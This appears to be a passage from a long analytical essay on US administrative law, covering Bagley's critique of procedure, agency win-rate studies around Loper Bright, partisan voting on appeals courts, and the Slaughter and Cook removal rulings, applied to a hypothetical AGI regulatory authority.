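The second defense is that procedure prevents capture, in which a small, well-organized group bends an agency's decisions at the public's expense. Reformers hoped that open proceedings and alert judges would give everyone else a voice. Bagley objects that procedures cost money to use, so the groups that reformers wanted to restrain use them most. He cites figures for three stages of rulemaking:

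- **Before the proposal.** In a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters found that industry had 170 times as many contacts with the agency as public interest groups did.
- **During the comment period.** For the same rules, industry sent 81 percent of the comments and public interest groups sent 4 percent. The more comments a rule attracted, the more likely the EPA was to weaken it.
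- **In court.** Bagley counted 106 challenges to agency rulemaking in the federal courts in Washington, D.C., in 2015 and 2016. Regulated companies or their trade associations brought 66 of them, and public interest groups took part in 30.

Bagley explains the middle figure by arguing that an agency cannot predict which comments a judge will later consider important, so it has to answer nearly all of them. Industry can send thousands of technical pages and can afford to sue. The agency makes concessions because a weak rule is better than none.

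The figures may also weaken Bagley's case, because industry's advantage was greatest in private meetings and phone calls, where there is the least procedure, and smallest in court. An agency that cut its formal procedures might therefore hear even less from the public. Bagley partly answers this by arguing that the logical-outgrowth rule causes some of industry's advantage, because it pushes the real bargaining into the period before the proposal. He does not show that the bargaining would be more equal if courts dropped the rule.

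Bagley is more convincing on why judges are bad at detecting capture. A captured agency may serve an industry by never proposing a rule, which leaves a court little to review. If the agency does act, the industry's lawyers and experts can help it write an impressive justification. A judge who looks for careful reasoning may then uphold the captured agency's rule and strike down one from an honest agency that was short of staff.

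### What Bagley would cut and what he would keep

Bagley wants lawyers to be suspicious of new procedures and to reconsider old ones. He would rethink White House review of rules, lawsuits that challenge a rule before the agency has enforced it, the requirements that judges added to notice and comment, and nationwide injunctions, in which one judge blocks a policy for the whole country.

He also thinks judges are too quick to void an agency's action over a mistake. He made this case in a 2017 article, *Remedial Restraint in Administrative Law*, and in 2019 he called the habit "wasteful and unnecessary". An agency whose action is voided has to redo the work or abandon it, even if the mistake made no difference. Section 706 of the APA requires courts to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", which gives a judge grounds to let an action stand despite a harmless mistake.

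Suppose the AGI authority halts a training run but forgets to answer one of the company's technical objections, and the answer would not have changed its decision. If a judge voided the order, training could resume while the authority wrote the missing answer. On Bagley's approach, the halt would presumably stand. The drawback is that judges decide which mistakes are minor, which gives them more discretion than they would have if they had to correct every error.

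In a 2021 version of the article for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Bagley wrote that agencies should still give reasons for major actions, civil servants should keep their legal protections, and courts should still stop agencies from flouting the law. He also wants governments to hire and pay better staff, rely less on contractors and invest in technology, because he thinks bad decisions usually come from weak management or a lack of resources.

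He has since widened the argument. In *The State Capacity Crisis*, Schleicher and Bagley (2025) trace much of the failure of American government to states and cities, where opportunities to use procedure again favor organized groups. In his book *Why We Can't Have Nice Things*, which Barnes & Noble listed for release on December 1, 2026, Bagley blames legal reformers who began their work in the late 1960s.

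### Who gains when an AGI authority is slow

A judge may take a year to uphold an agency's decision. During that year, neither the agency nor the judge sets policy, and people who preferred the old policy keep it. If Bagley is right, these people may gain the most from judicial review, but the question of whether review moves power from agencies to judges leaves them out.

If companies may train AI models until an authority stops them, delay would mostly help the companies. Every extra study or hearing would give them more time, and a training run could finish before the case does. Congress could reverse this by requiring a license before training begins. Companies would then have to wait for the authority to complete its procedures, and each new step would help opponents of AI. Bagley's claim that procedure favors deregulation holds best where private conduct is legal until an agency acts.

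If an authority ran its own AI project, procedural steps before it opened a data center or started a training run would slow the technology itself. People who think the project is dangerous might welcome the delay, while people who fear that a private or foreign rival will build it first would not. Bagley wants to judge agencies by how well they advance the public's goals, but that standard gives little guidance when the public disagrees about whether to build the technology at all.

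The case for light review is weakest if one authority both regulates private builders and competes with them, because it could quickly shut them down and go on building quickly itself. The Federal Reserve, Bagley's model of a trusted agency with little procedure, supervises banks but does not compete with them for customers. Bagley also says that agencies with fewer procedures would still answer to Congress and the president, but an insulated authority would largely escape the president's control.

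### Kovacs and the text of the APA

Kathryn Kovacs, a law professor at Rutgers, agrees with nearly all of Bagley's argument. Her reply, *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, adds a legal point that she thinks he left out. She argues that much of what he wants from the law of procedure is already in the APA. Courts make agencies compile a record, disclose the information behind a proposal and write long explanations of the final rule. Kovacs finds that these demands contradict the Act's text and history. Congress debated administrative reform for seventeen years before it settled on the APA, and she thinks judges should respect that compromise instead of adding to it.

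Kovacs's argument has a practical advantage, because judges who would ignore a plea for progressive government may listen to an argument about statutory text. But the text may not always support the results progressives want. Kovacs acknowledges that a close reading might require more trial-like hearings for some rules, which would slow agencies down. She also thought that Chevron might be compatible with the APA, but the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2024.

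Other readers may want procedure because it slows agencies, so Bagley's evidence that it does will not trouble them. Jeffrey Pojanowski, who reviewed the article favorably in the online journal Jotwell, points out that people who consider modern agencies unconstitutional may accept heavy procedure as a second-best way to restrain them.

### "President Trump is temporary"

The objection that has gained the most force since 2019 is that procedure protects people from a lawless president. Bagley anticipated it, conceding that it was an awkward time to attack procedural rules because progressives were using them against the Trump administration. But he wrote that "President Trump is temporary; administrative law is not," and warned that a system built around fear of a "pathological presidency" might do more harm than such a presidency would. In his 2021 essay, he added that a government too constrained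 to get things done could make voters want a strongman. That is plausible, though he offers little evidence for it.

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his opponents again went to court, where procedural rules had helped them during his first term, as in the DACA case. Moynihan (2025), in *Rescuing state capacity*, shares Bagley's concern about procedure and calls proceduralism a "creeping threat" to government, but describes the new politicization of the civil service as a more immediate one. Democracy Journal's *Rethinking State Capacity* defends well-designed procedures as the way the public's ideas reach Washington.

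Bagley still opposed nationwide injunctions in a May 2025 interview, Connecticut Public's *Will the Supreme Court stop nationwide injunctions?* (2025). He agreed that the traditional checks on the executive had weakened, but said "Trump really is temporary." He argued that nationwide injunctions let partisans choose a friendly court and win with a single ruling, and that Democrats had suffered from them when judges in Texas blocked Biden's policies. He thought that precedents from the higher courts would eventually protect people who had not sued, and he expected the administration to obey those precedents.

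A month later, in Trump v. CASA, the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to limit these injunctions but did not abolish them, as Stanford Law School's *Nationwide Injunctions After CASA* explains. The decision gave Bagley much of one reform on his 2019 list at a time when many progressives least wanted it.

His remark is out of date in one respect. The control over agency heads that presidents gained in June 2026 will outlast Trump's presidency, so people who want procedure to restrain the White House are no longer thinking only of him.

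Events have helped Bagley's case in another respect. A president can weaken an agency with very little procedure by not enforcing its laws, but a successor who wants to write new rules has to go through every step of rulemaking. Procedure seems to protect people best when the government acts against them, as it did with the DACA immigrants, and worst when they need the government to act.

### Seven County

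Less than a year after Loper Bright, the Supreme Court told judges to interfere less in the large field of environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The case concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin that the Surface Transportation Board had approved. The D.C. Circuit faulted the Board's study for giving too little attention to other projects the railway would serve or encourage.

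In May 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, with Gorsuch not participating. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the lower court had not given the Board "substantial" deference and had misread NEPA, which did not require the Board to study separate projects. Kavanaugh's opinion called NEPA a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted in Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025).

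Bagley found "much to like" in the decision. In *The Supreme Court's Green Double Standard*, he called the courts' efforts to police NEPA disastrous and doubted that the environmental groups' defeat was necessarily bad for the environment.

The Court says its opinion is consistent with Loper Bright. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seven County v. Eagle County* highlights the Court's distinction between an agency's reading of a statute, which judges review de novo, and its use of delegated discretion. That distinction is as hard to draw here as in other cases, because whether a railway study must cover oil wells many miles away could be a question about what NEPA means or about how thorough a study should be.

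The *Seven County* decision is weak evidence of a general return to deference. Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled for a challenger under NEPA, so what was new was the rebuke to lower courts. Glicksman, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, sees a conflict between the Court's usual hostility to agencies and its usual narrow reading of NEPA, and in this case the narrow reading prevailed. Still, the Court's three liberals agreed with the result, so it is hard to dismiss as a favor to industry from the conservative majority.

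An AGI authority that built its own data centers would probably benefit from Seven County, because opponents would find it harder to stop construction over a gap in an environmental study. An authority that halted private training runs would gain less, because the companies could still challenge its interpretation of its own powers.

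## What the case counts show about who wins and how judges vote

If Loper Bright moved power from agencies to judges, agencies should now lose some cases they would once have won. Some researchers have looked for this change in the agency win rate, the share of litigated cases in which the court sides with the agency. Others have sorted votes by the party of the president who appointed each judge, to see whether judges check agencies neutrally.

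### Win rates under Chevron

The largest hand count from the Chevron years is Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017). It covers published federal appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013 that cited Chevron and reviewed an agency's reading of a statute it administers. Barnett and Walker found 1,327 decisions containing 1,558 such readings. For each reading, they recorded which standard the court applied and whether the agency won.

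| Standard the court applied | Readings | Agency win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chevron deference | 1,166 | 77.4% |
| None chosen | 107 | 66.4% |
| Skidmore respect | 168 | 56.0% |
| Independent judgment | 117 | 38.5% |

In the appeals courts, agencies were twice as likely to win under Chevron as under independent judgment. The gap was much smaller at the Supreme Court, where William Eskridge and Lauren Baer had earlier found that agencies won 76.2 percent of cases under Chevron and 66.0 percent under independent judgment. Barnett and Walker concluded that the choice of standard seemed to matter in the appeals courts, even if it made little difference to the Justices.

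Agencies owed most of their success to Chevron's second step. Courts stopped at the first step in 30 percent of the Chevron cases, and agencies won only 39 percent of those. In the 70 percent that reached the second step, where courts had to accept any permissible agency reading of the statute, agencies won 93.8 percent.

Those figures also give reason to doubt that the standard caused the result. A judge could call the statute clear to reject an agency reading he or she disliked at step one, or call it ambiguous to defer to a reading he or she liked. Barnett and Walker acknowledge that their data cannot rule this out. They point out that courts applied Chevron to almost the same share of conservative readings (73.8 percent) as liberal ones (75.4 percent). That is mildly reassuring, but it does not show whether individual judges chose the standard that suited the outcome they wanted.

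The sample is also limited to decisions that cited Chevron, so its 117 cases of independent judgment are ones in which the court brought up Chevron and then declined to defer. Those cases probably went worse for agencies than typical cases would, so the agencies' 38.5 percent win rate in them was never a good forecast of how agencies would do after Chevron was overruled.

### Win rates since Loper Bright

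James Goodwin and Federico Holm of the Center for Progressive Reform counted 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the decision. They recorded a win whenever the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if it rejected the rule for some other reason. Agencies won 52 of the cases, or 57 percent, compared with more than 70 percent in studies of Chevron. Their chances depended heavily on how the court resolved the question:

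| How the court resolved it | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier Chevron ruling settled it | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Congress had delegated discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court found the best reading itself | 49 | 27 | 55% |

Goodwin and Holm print the rate for unambiguous statutes as 19 percent, but 4 wins in 19 cases is 21 percent.

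Skidmore respect made little difference. Courts considered it in 15 of the 49 cases in the last row, and agencies won 8 of those 15, about the same rate as in the other 34. A few judges used it against the agency, for example because the agency's reading departed from its past practice.

Agencies win almost as often when courts find delegated discretion as they did at Chevron's second step. But courts found such discretion in only 20 percent of Goodwin and Holm's cases, whereas they reached the second step in 70 percent of Barnett and Walker's Chevron cases. Vermeule predicted that deference would return under another name. So far it has done so in only a minority of cases, unless judges are also quietly deferring when they claim to find the best reading themselves. Goodwin and Holm think courts could have found discretion more often, and list "crime of child abuse" among the terms that judges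 chose to define themselves.

With only 91 cases, chance alone could move the overall rate by about ten points either way. The fall from above 70 percent is probably larger than chance would produce, but its size is uncertain, and the two studies selected their cases differently.

Goodwin called Loper Bright "anti-democratic" in a blog post about the study. Ryan Mulvey, in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), looks at the same numbers and replies that a lower win rate for agencies is what the decision was meant to achieve. In his view, Chevron rewarded agencies for going beyond the powers Congress gave them, and courts are now stopping them. He thinks the agencies' poor record under unambiguous statutes proves this.

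That record is weaker evidence than he suggests, because agencies also lost most of the cases that courts decided at Chevron's first step. An agency's win rate cannot show who read the statute correctly. It would fall whether judges were correcting agencies that had overreached or replacing sensible readings with their own.

Mulvey is more persuasive when he questions the category of unambiguous statutes. Loper Bright does not require judges to decide first whether a statute is ambiguous. Goodwin and Holm suggest that agencies should argue that key terms are ambiguous, because agencies win more often when courts find them ambiguous. But a judge who is sure the agency is wrong will naturally call the statute clear. If the judge's confidence explains both the label and the agency's loss, arguing for ambiguity will help agencies less than the table suggests.

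### New rules and individual orders

An earlier count found that agencies lost far more often when defending new rules than when defending orders in individual matters, such as permits and enforcement actions. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, studied decisions that cited the case in its first six months, including 111 from the appeals courts and 121 from trial courts that discussed it seriously. When people directly challenged a new rule, courts fully upheld it in 6 decisions and blocked it, struck it down or sent it back in 31, so the challenged rules failed 83.8 percent of the time. Courts upheld 54 individual orders and found 22 wholly or partly invalid, so agencies won 71 percent of those cases. Across all civil cases, the government won 62.8 percent.

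Craig's explanation is that orders usually apply a statute in familiar ways, while new rules are more likely to use it in new ways. Judges also framed the dispute as one about the limits of the agency's authority in 18 decisions on new rules but in only 5 on orders.

The figure of 83.8 percent overstates the effect of Loper Bright. Several of the decisions it counts concerned the same Biden-era policy of treating discrimination based on gender identity as sex discrimination. Some were temporary blocks rather than final rulings, and others faulted the agency's reasoning rather than its reading of the statute. States such as Texas, Kansas and Florida brought some of the suits in federal courts at home, where they may have expected sympathetic judges. Craig herself thinks courts would have overturned many of these rules even without Loper Bright.

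If the difference lasts, it would matter to an AGI authority. Halting a single training run would be an order, but a regulation defining "the public" to include a company's own staff would be a new rule, which judges would presumably treat more skeptically.

By January 2026, agencies were still winning about 60 percent of their cases, according to Lindsay Clayton, who helps run the Justice Department's tax litigation. She told a conference that this rate was fairly consistent with the past, the journalist Tim Shaw reported in *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg 'Tsunami'*. Whether it is consistent depends on which past rate is used for comparison.

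### A century and a half of cases

*Deference Realities* (March 2026), by the Cornell law professor Edward Stiglitz, offers a much longer comparison. Stiglitz started with about 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the appeals courts since 1875. Because there were too many for a person to read, he trained language models to read them. One identified about 28,000 cases in which a court reviewed an agency's reading of a statute. Others, trained on hundreds of cases that four law students had labeled by hand, summarized each case and determined whether the agency had won. On a common accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the first step scored 0.92 and the determination of who won scored 0.84.

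This method avoids the main weakness of Barnett and Walker's sample, because it finds cases whether or not the court cited Chevron. It also lets Stiglitz compare three periods: mostly independent review up to 1937, partial deference up to 1983, and the Chevron period, for which his data end in 2020.

In the appeals courts, agencies won about 60 percent of their cases in each period. At the Supreme Court, their win rate fell from about 60 to about 50 percent, even though the law was becoming more deferential. Stiglitz treats the Supreme Court result with caution because the Justices choose which cases to hear.

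Raw averages could mislead, since the judges, agencies and statutes all changed over the same years. Stiglitz therefore also looked at shorter windows around 1937 and 1984, from five to forty years on each side. Some tests compared the same judge's decisions, or the same agency's results, before and after the change. Almost none of the appeals-court estimates for Chevron differed clearly from zero. In all but one test, he could rule out an effect as large as 5 percentage points, which is how much an agency's chances would typically differ between two appeals courts picked at random. About as many individual agencies did worse after Chevron as did better.

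An older study by Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott suggested a bigger effect. It found that appeals courts sided with agencies 76 percent of the time in 1984, the year of Chevron, and 81 percent in 1985. But the rate had already risen from 61 percent in 1975, and by 1988 it was back to 76 percent. Stiglitz's data also vary considerably from year to year, so comparing two adjacent years proves little.

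Stiglitz's long-run average for agencies' win rate in the appeals courts is 58 percent, almost exactly what Goodwin and Holm found after Loper Bright. Agencies have lost a good deal of ground since 2024 compared with Barnett and Walker's cases, but none compared with Stiglitz's. The comparison with Stiglitz is also imperfect, because Goodwin and Holm counted only cases that engaged seriously with Loper Bright. But it suggests that some of the apparent fall comes from how researchers chose the Chevron cases.

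Stiglitz suspects that the wording of the rule matters less than judges' working conditions. Courts lack the time to examine most agency decisions from scratch, so they will tend to accept the agency's view in routine cases whatever the doctrine is. In the few cases judges care about, any doctrine is flexible enough for them to reach the result they want. He recommends studying how agencies fare when courts gain law clerks or judges, as they did in 1930 and 1978.

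### How a steady win rate can hide a change

A flat win rate does not prove that the rule has no effect, because agencies can respond to it. Imagine an agency that issues 100 readings of its statutes under each rule, some cautious and some bold, all of which end up in court. The numbers are invented:

| | Cautious readings | Share upheld | Bold readings | Share upheld | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
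| Deference | 60 | 90% | 40 | 50% | 54 + 20 = 74 |
| Strict review | 90 | 80% | 10 | 20% | 72 + 2 = 74 |

The agency won 74 cases under either rule, even though strict review made both kinds of reading less likely to survive. A count of wins also leaves out the 30 of 40 bold readings that the agency gave up under strict review before any judge saw them. Under deference, 20 bold readings became settled policy, compared with only 2 under strict review. An AGI authority that expected to lose might never claim power over a company's internal models, and no count of court cases would include that decision.

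Barnett and Walker cite Walker's survey of 128 officials who draft rules, which gave some support to the idea that agencies read statutes more aggressively when they are confident of Chevron deference. At the 2026 conference, a Treasury lawyer said that his department now explains its legal authority at the start of each rule, though he added that it had always tried to stay within the statute.

Stiglitz anticipated this problem and built a simple model of it. Each reading has a degree of boldness between 0 and 1, and each judge will uphold readings up to a personal limit. The agency prefers bolder readings, but it gets nothing if it loses, and it does not know which judge will hear the case. If the judges' limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agency's best choice under strict review is a boldness of 0.5, and it wins half the time.

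If deference made every judge accept readings up to 0.2 bolder than before, the agency would win 70 percent of its cases by staying at 0.5. But it would do better by moving to 0.6, even though it would then win only 60 percent. Half of the extra 0.2 would go into a bolder reading, and the other half would raise its chance of winning.

In this model, deference should still raise the win rate somewhat, and Stiglitz argues that a large effect should have shown up in his data. The agency in the invented table is more extreme and adjusts until its win rate is back where it started. A cautious legal department might do that if it aimed to lose no more than about a quarter of its cases. Stiglitz's results make a large effect of Chevron on win rates unlikely, but they do not measure how many bold readings agencies tried or abandoned.

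Challengers adapt as well. Barnett and Walker, who had both litigated such cases, note that companies often do not sue when they expect a court to defer. Once deference ends, some of them will sue, and agencies will win some of those cases. The agencies' win rate could therefore hold up even as they face more lawsuits and lose more rules.

Stiglitz thinks this is a smaller problem for agency cases than for private disputes, most of which settle. Important rules affect so many interests that somebody nearly always sues. In the 1980s, the head of the EPA reported that 80 percent of its rules over ten years had led to lawsuits, although later researchers found a lower share. Stiglitz also found no drop in appeals-court cases after Chevron. His search returned 1,710 in 1983 and 1,942 in 1985.

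To see how much unlitigated disputes could matter, he calculated best and worst cases for the agencies. If 25 percent of disputes stayed out of court before the change in 1937 and 40 percent did afterward, the true effect on the win rate could range from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 11. The range is much narrower if that share hardly changed, so the estimate depends heavily on an assumption that nobody can check directly.

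The months just after a change in the rule may be the most revealing, because courts are then applying the new standard to readings that agencies adopted under the old one. In the invented example, strict judges would first face the old mix of 60 cautious and 40 bold readings. They would uphold 48 of the cautious readings and 8 of the bold ones, so the agency's win rate would fall from 74 to 56 percent, then recover as the agency adjusted. That figure is close to Goodwin and Holm's 57 percent only by coincidence. But if Mulvey is right that Chevron encouraged overreach, the real win rate should also fall, then recover over the next few years as agencies become more careful. Critics of Loper Bright could expect the same recovery, but would say it happened because agencies gave up on useful policies.

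### How judges vote by party

Several recent counts suggest that judges often apply the law differently depending on which party appointed them, contrary to what supporters of strict review expect.

Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB’s Court Tests* (2026) analyzed 187 contested cases since March 2021 in which appeals courts reviewed decisions of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that rules on disputes between employers and workers. The board won nearly 75 percent overall. It won 81 percent before panels with a majority of Democratic appointees, 70 percent before panels with a majority of Republican appointees, and 62 percent before panels made up only of Republican appointees. Trump appointees wrote 11 of the 12 dissents in cases that the board won.

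Part of this gap may come from differences between the cases. Employers have some choice about where to sue, and their choices helped make the Republican-majority Fifth Circuit the third most common venue. The D.C. Circuit does not fit the pattern. Democratic appointees hold seven of its eleven active seats, yet the board won 76 percent of the time there, about the same as nationwide.

*Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President* (Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler 2026) largely avoids the problem of where people sue by comparing three-judge appeals panels in the same court and year, which are assigned more or less at random. The sample covers 32,771 panels from 2017 to 2025, in all kinds of cases. All-Democratic panels reached a conservative result in about 46 percent of cases, and all-Republican panels did so about 22 percentage points more often. Replacing every judge on a panel with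 an appointee of the other party would therefore change the result in at least one case in five.

The researchers estimate that the gap grew from about 5 points in 1970 to about 20 by 2025. They found no sign that Trump's appointees produce different results from other Republican appointees, but Trump's appointees dissent more often, especially when they sit with two Democratic appointees.

Dissents are rare, at about 7 for every 100 majority opinions, but that doesn't prove that judges mostly agree about the law. A gap of 22 points could hardly exist alongside so few dissents if judges always voted as they would have alone, so judges in the minority must often go along with their colleagues.

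The study's coding is crude. For example, it counts any vote for a criminal defendant as liberal, whatever the legal issue. It also does not separate agency cases from the rest. The study is strong evidence that party affects results in general, but weaker evidence about how much party affects the review of agencies.

The widest gaps appear in challenges to President Trump's policies. In 2025, Trump's own appointees to the appeals courts voted to let his policies take effect 133 times and against them 12 times, or 92 percent in his favor, according to a New York Times analysis described in the ABA Journal's *Trump’s appellate judge appointees have voted overwhelmingly in his favor*. Other Republican appointees backed the administration 68 percent of the time and Democratic appointees 27 percent, according to Particle.news' *NYT Finds Trump-Appointed Appeals Judges Back Him 92% of the Time*.

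Three Trump appointees on the D.C. Circuit, Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Justin Walker, cast more than half of the votes in the first figure, 75 for the administration and 3 against. Without them, Trump's appointees still sided with the administration 58 times out of 67, or 87 percent, so the pattern does not depend on those three.

The administration also won more often in higher courts. It won 25 percent of the time in trial courts, 51 percent in appeals courts and 88 percent in the Supreme Court, according to an Axios summary of the Times's count quoted in prorevnews' *Trump's appeal court judges have backed him 92% of time* (2026). Court Accountability, a watchdog group, counted 245 trial-court orders and found a higher win rate of 41 percent, The Daily Beast reports. The two counts presumably included different orders. In Court Accountability's count, Republican appointees sided with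 the administration 46 percent of the time and Democratic appointees 39 percent. Party seems to matter less in trial courts than on appeal, perhaps because trial judges spend more of their time on facts and know that a higher court can reverse them.

These cases raised many kinds of legal question, some constitutional, and many rulings decided only whether a policy could operate during the lawsuit. The cases were also unusually political. The gap is much smaller in ordinary cases, and judges sometimes rule against the president who chose them, as two of Trump's appointees did in the tariff case.

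Across the two counts, Republican appointees were tougher than Democratic appointees on the labor board, which operated under President Biden for most of the period, and easier on Trump's administration. Neither group consistently favors or opposes agencies, so the split seems to depend partly on whose policy is under review. This is equally a problem for people who defend strict review as neutral and for critics who describe the courts as simply hostile to government.

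### Whether deference narrows the gap

The figures for Chevron's second step somewhat support Walker's argument that deference makes judging less partisan. Agencies won 93.8 percent of the cases that reached it, which left little room for Republican and Democratic appointees to disagree. If each group had decided half of those cases, their rates of upholding agencies could have differed by at most about 12 points, even if one group had upheld every reading.

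But judges could disagree about whether to reach the second step. Stiglitz cites a 2018 study by Barnett, Walker and Christina Boyd in which political considerations affected whether judges used Chevron deference. Barnett and Walker describe a study of Supreme Court decisions from 1989 to 2005, in which Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein concluded that Chevron had not stopped the Justices from upholding the readings they liked politically.

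Stiglitz points out that deference can even widen the gap between Democratic and Republican appointees, because it changes the votes only of judges who would otherwise have narrowly rejected the agency's reading. For example, if 8 of 10 Democratic appointees and 4 of 10 Republican appointees would uphold a rule under strict review, the gap is four votes. If deference adds one Democratic appointee and four Republican ones, the votes become 9 and 8, and the gap shrinks to one. If it adds two Democratic appointees and only one Republican, the votes become 10 and 5, and the gap grows to five.

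The historical record does not settle the question. The party gap that Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler measured kept growing through the Chevron years, so deference did not stop it from growing. The gap might have grown faster in agency cases without Chevron, but their figures do not separate agency cases from others.

Loper Bright seems more likely to widen the gap than to narrow it. Courts once sent most Chevron cases to a second step that agencies almost always passed. They now decide more than half of their cases by finding the best reading themselves, and agencies win only 55 percent of those. That leaves much more room for judges' politics to affect the result, though nobody has yet shown that it does. The labor board cases could offer a first test because they include decisions from before and after June 2024, but Bloomberg Law reports a single set of figures for the whole period.

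## Whether agencies are still insulated after Trump v. Slaughter

By statute, the president could dismiss only for cause the heads of dozens of agencies, including the National Labor Relations Board. Those protections rested on Humphrey's Executor v. United States, a 1935 precedent that the Supreme Court overruled on June 29, 2026. Critics of Loper Bright object that judges are less accountable than agency heads, and that objection is much stronger if agency heads answer to an elected president.

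### Two firings at the Federal Trade Commission

Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to stop unfair methods of competition. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without alleging any of the statutory grounds for removal. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for back pay. The Supreme Court had held in Myers v. United States (1926) that a president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, but it ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC held no executive power. It called the commission's work "quasi-legislative" when the commission filled in the details of a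 statute or reported to Congress, and "quasi-judicial" when it helped the courts. Congress later created many more agencies of the same kind.

In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a trial court, citing Humphrey's Executor, ordered that she be reinstated. The Supreme Court suspended that order and then ruled for Trump, 6 to 3.

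Chief Justice Roberts set out the majority's reasoning in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026):

1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must take care that the laws are faithfully executed.
2. No president can do this alone, so other officers exercise the power on the president's behalf.
3. The president cannot be responsible for officers whom he cannot remove.
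4. An agency that carries out a statute against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it".
5. The president must therefore be able to dismiss its heads at will.

Roberts also relied on the First Congress, which he read as accepting this power when it set up the first departments in 1789. The FTC was an easy case for him because it issues binding rules, decides cases itself and sues on behalf of the United States.

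Justice Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson, answered that the Constitution does not mention removal. In her view, the debates of 1789 settled only that the president had some power to remove officials, so Congress could still limit it. Congress and presidents of both parties had created independent agencies since 1887, and she thought the Court should have left the question to them. Roberts replied that a statute cannot reduce a power the Constitution grants. He added that Slaughter's test, which would allow any reasonable limit on removal, would let Congress insulate the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department.

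Sotomayor has the better argument on precedent, since Humphrey's Executor had upheld the same limit on removing FTC commissioners. But that decision relied on the claim that the FTC has no executive power, which Slaughter herself did not try to defend, so Roberts has the better argument about its reasoning.

The ruling may reach well below agency heads. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the protections against removal now in question include those of lower-ranking officers, the administrative judges who hear agencies' cases, and ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad".

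### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court protected Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 a housing official accused Cook of claiming two homes as her main residence on mortgage documents before she joined the board. Trump publicly demanded that she resign and fired her days later. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history.

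In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to leave in place a lower court's order keeping Cook in office while her case continues. Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that the law entitled her to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond, which a social media post did not give her. Trump may try again to remove her if he follows that procedure.

Roberts also held that the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal is constitutional. He saw the Federal Reserve as continuing the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which were largely free of presidential control. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin a national bank's credit.

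Justice Thomas objected that the early banks did not regulate anyone. Roberts conceded that the modern bank is more powerful than its predecessors, but said the principle of keeping politics out of monetary policy had not changed. Peter Shane, a law professor who opposes both Thomas's and the majority's views of presidential power, thinks Thomas was right about the history. In The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026), Shane's summary of the two rulings is that the president controls all executive power unless Congress took some of it away early enough for the Court to accept.

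That principle could apply to other subjects where short-term politics does lasting damage, including AI, but the history could not. Mukunda (2026) points out in *AI has no future without credible regulation* that a new AI agency would have no long tradition of independent AI regulation to invoke. He argues that regulating AI matters more than monetary policy if the industry is right about the dangers, but the Court did not base the exception on importance. Congress probably could not get around this by giving the job to the Federal Reserve, since Roberts noted that the ruling did not suggest Congress could add regulatory powers only distantly related to monetary policy.

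The Cook case also shows how much an insulated body depends on judges. The government argued that the president alone decides what counts as "cause". Roberts rejected this, citing Loper Bright's rule that courts decide the limits of an official's discretion. He then read "cause" as a substantial requirement, because otherwise any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal. When judges interpret statutes independently, they limit what an insulated body may do to companies, but they also stop the president from defining "cause" so loosely that the body loses its protection.

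### What Congress could still build for AI

An authority that licensed AI developers or halted their training runs would be using government power against private parties, so after Slaughter, a law protecting the authority's heads from dismissal would very likely be unconstitutional. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, concludes that the ruling rules out an independent AI regulator, one of the most popular ideas in AI policy. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent body to license AI in 2023, and industry leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress.

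Congress might be able to protect the heads of an office that only tested AI models and reported what it found from removal. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and he left open whether purely investigative offices hold executive power. Such an office could warn that a training run was dangerous but could not stop it. It is less clear whether Congress could protect the heads of an authority that built AI itself and regulated nobody, because the Court declined to define the outer limits of executive power.

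Congress could also make a regulator harder for one party to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote, before a commission can act. On a commission split between the parties, a supermajority rule would force the president's appointees to win over a member of the other party. But the president could now fire the members who refused. If too few remained for a vote, the commission could not act, and The Regulatory Review essay warns that presidents can disable agencies this way.

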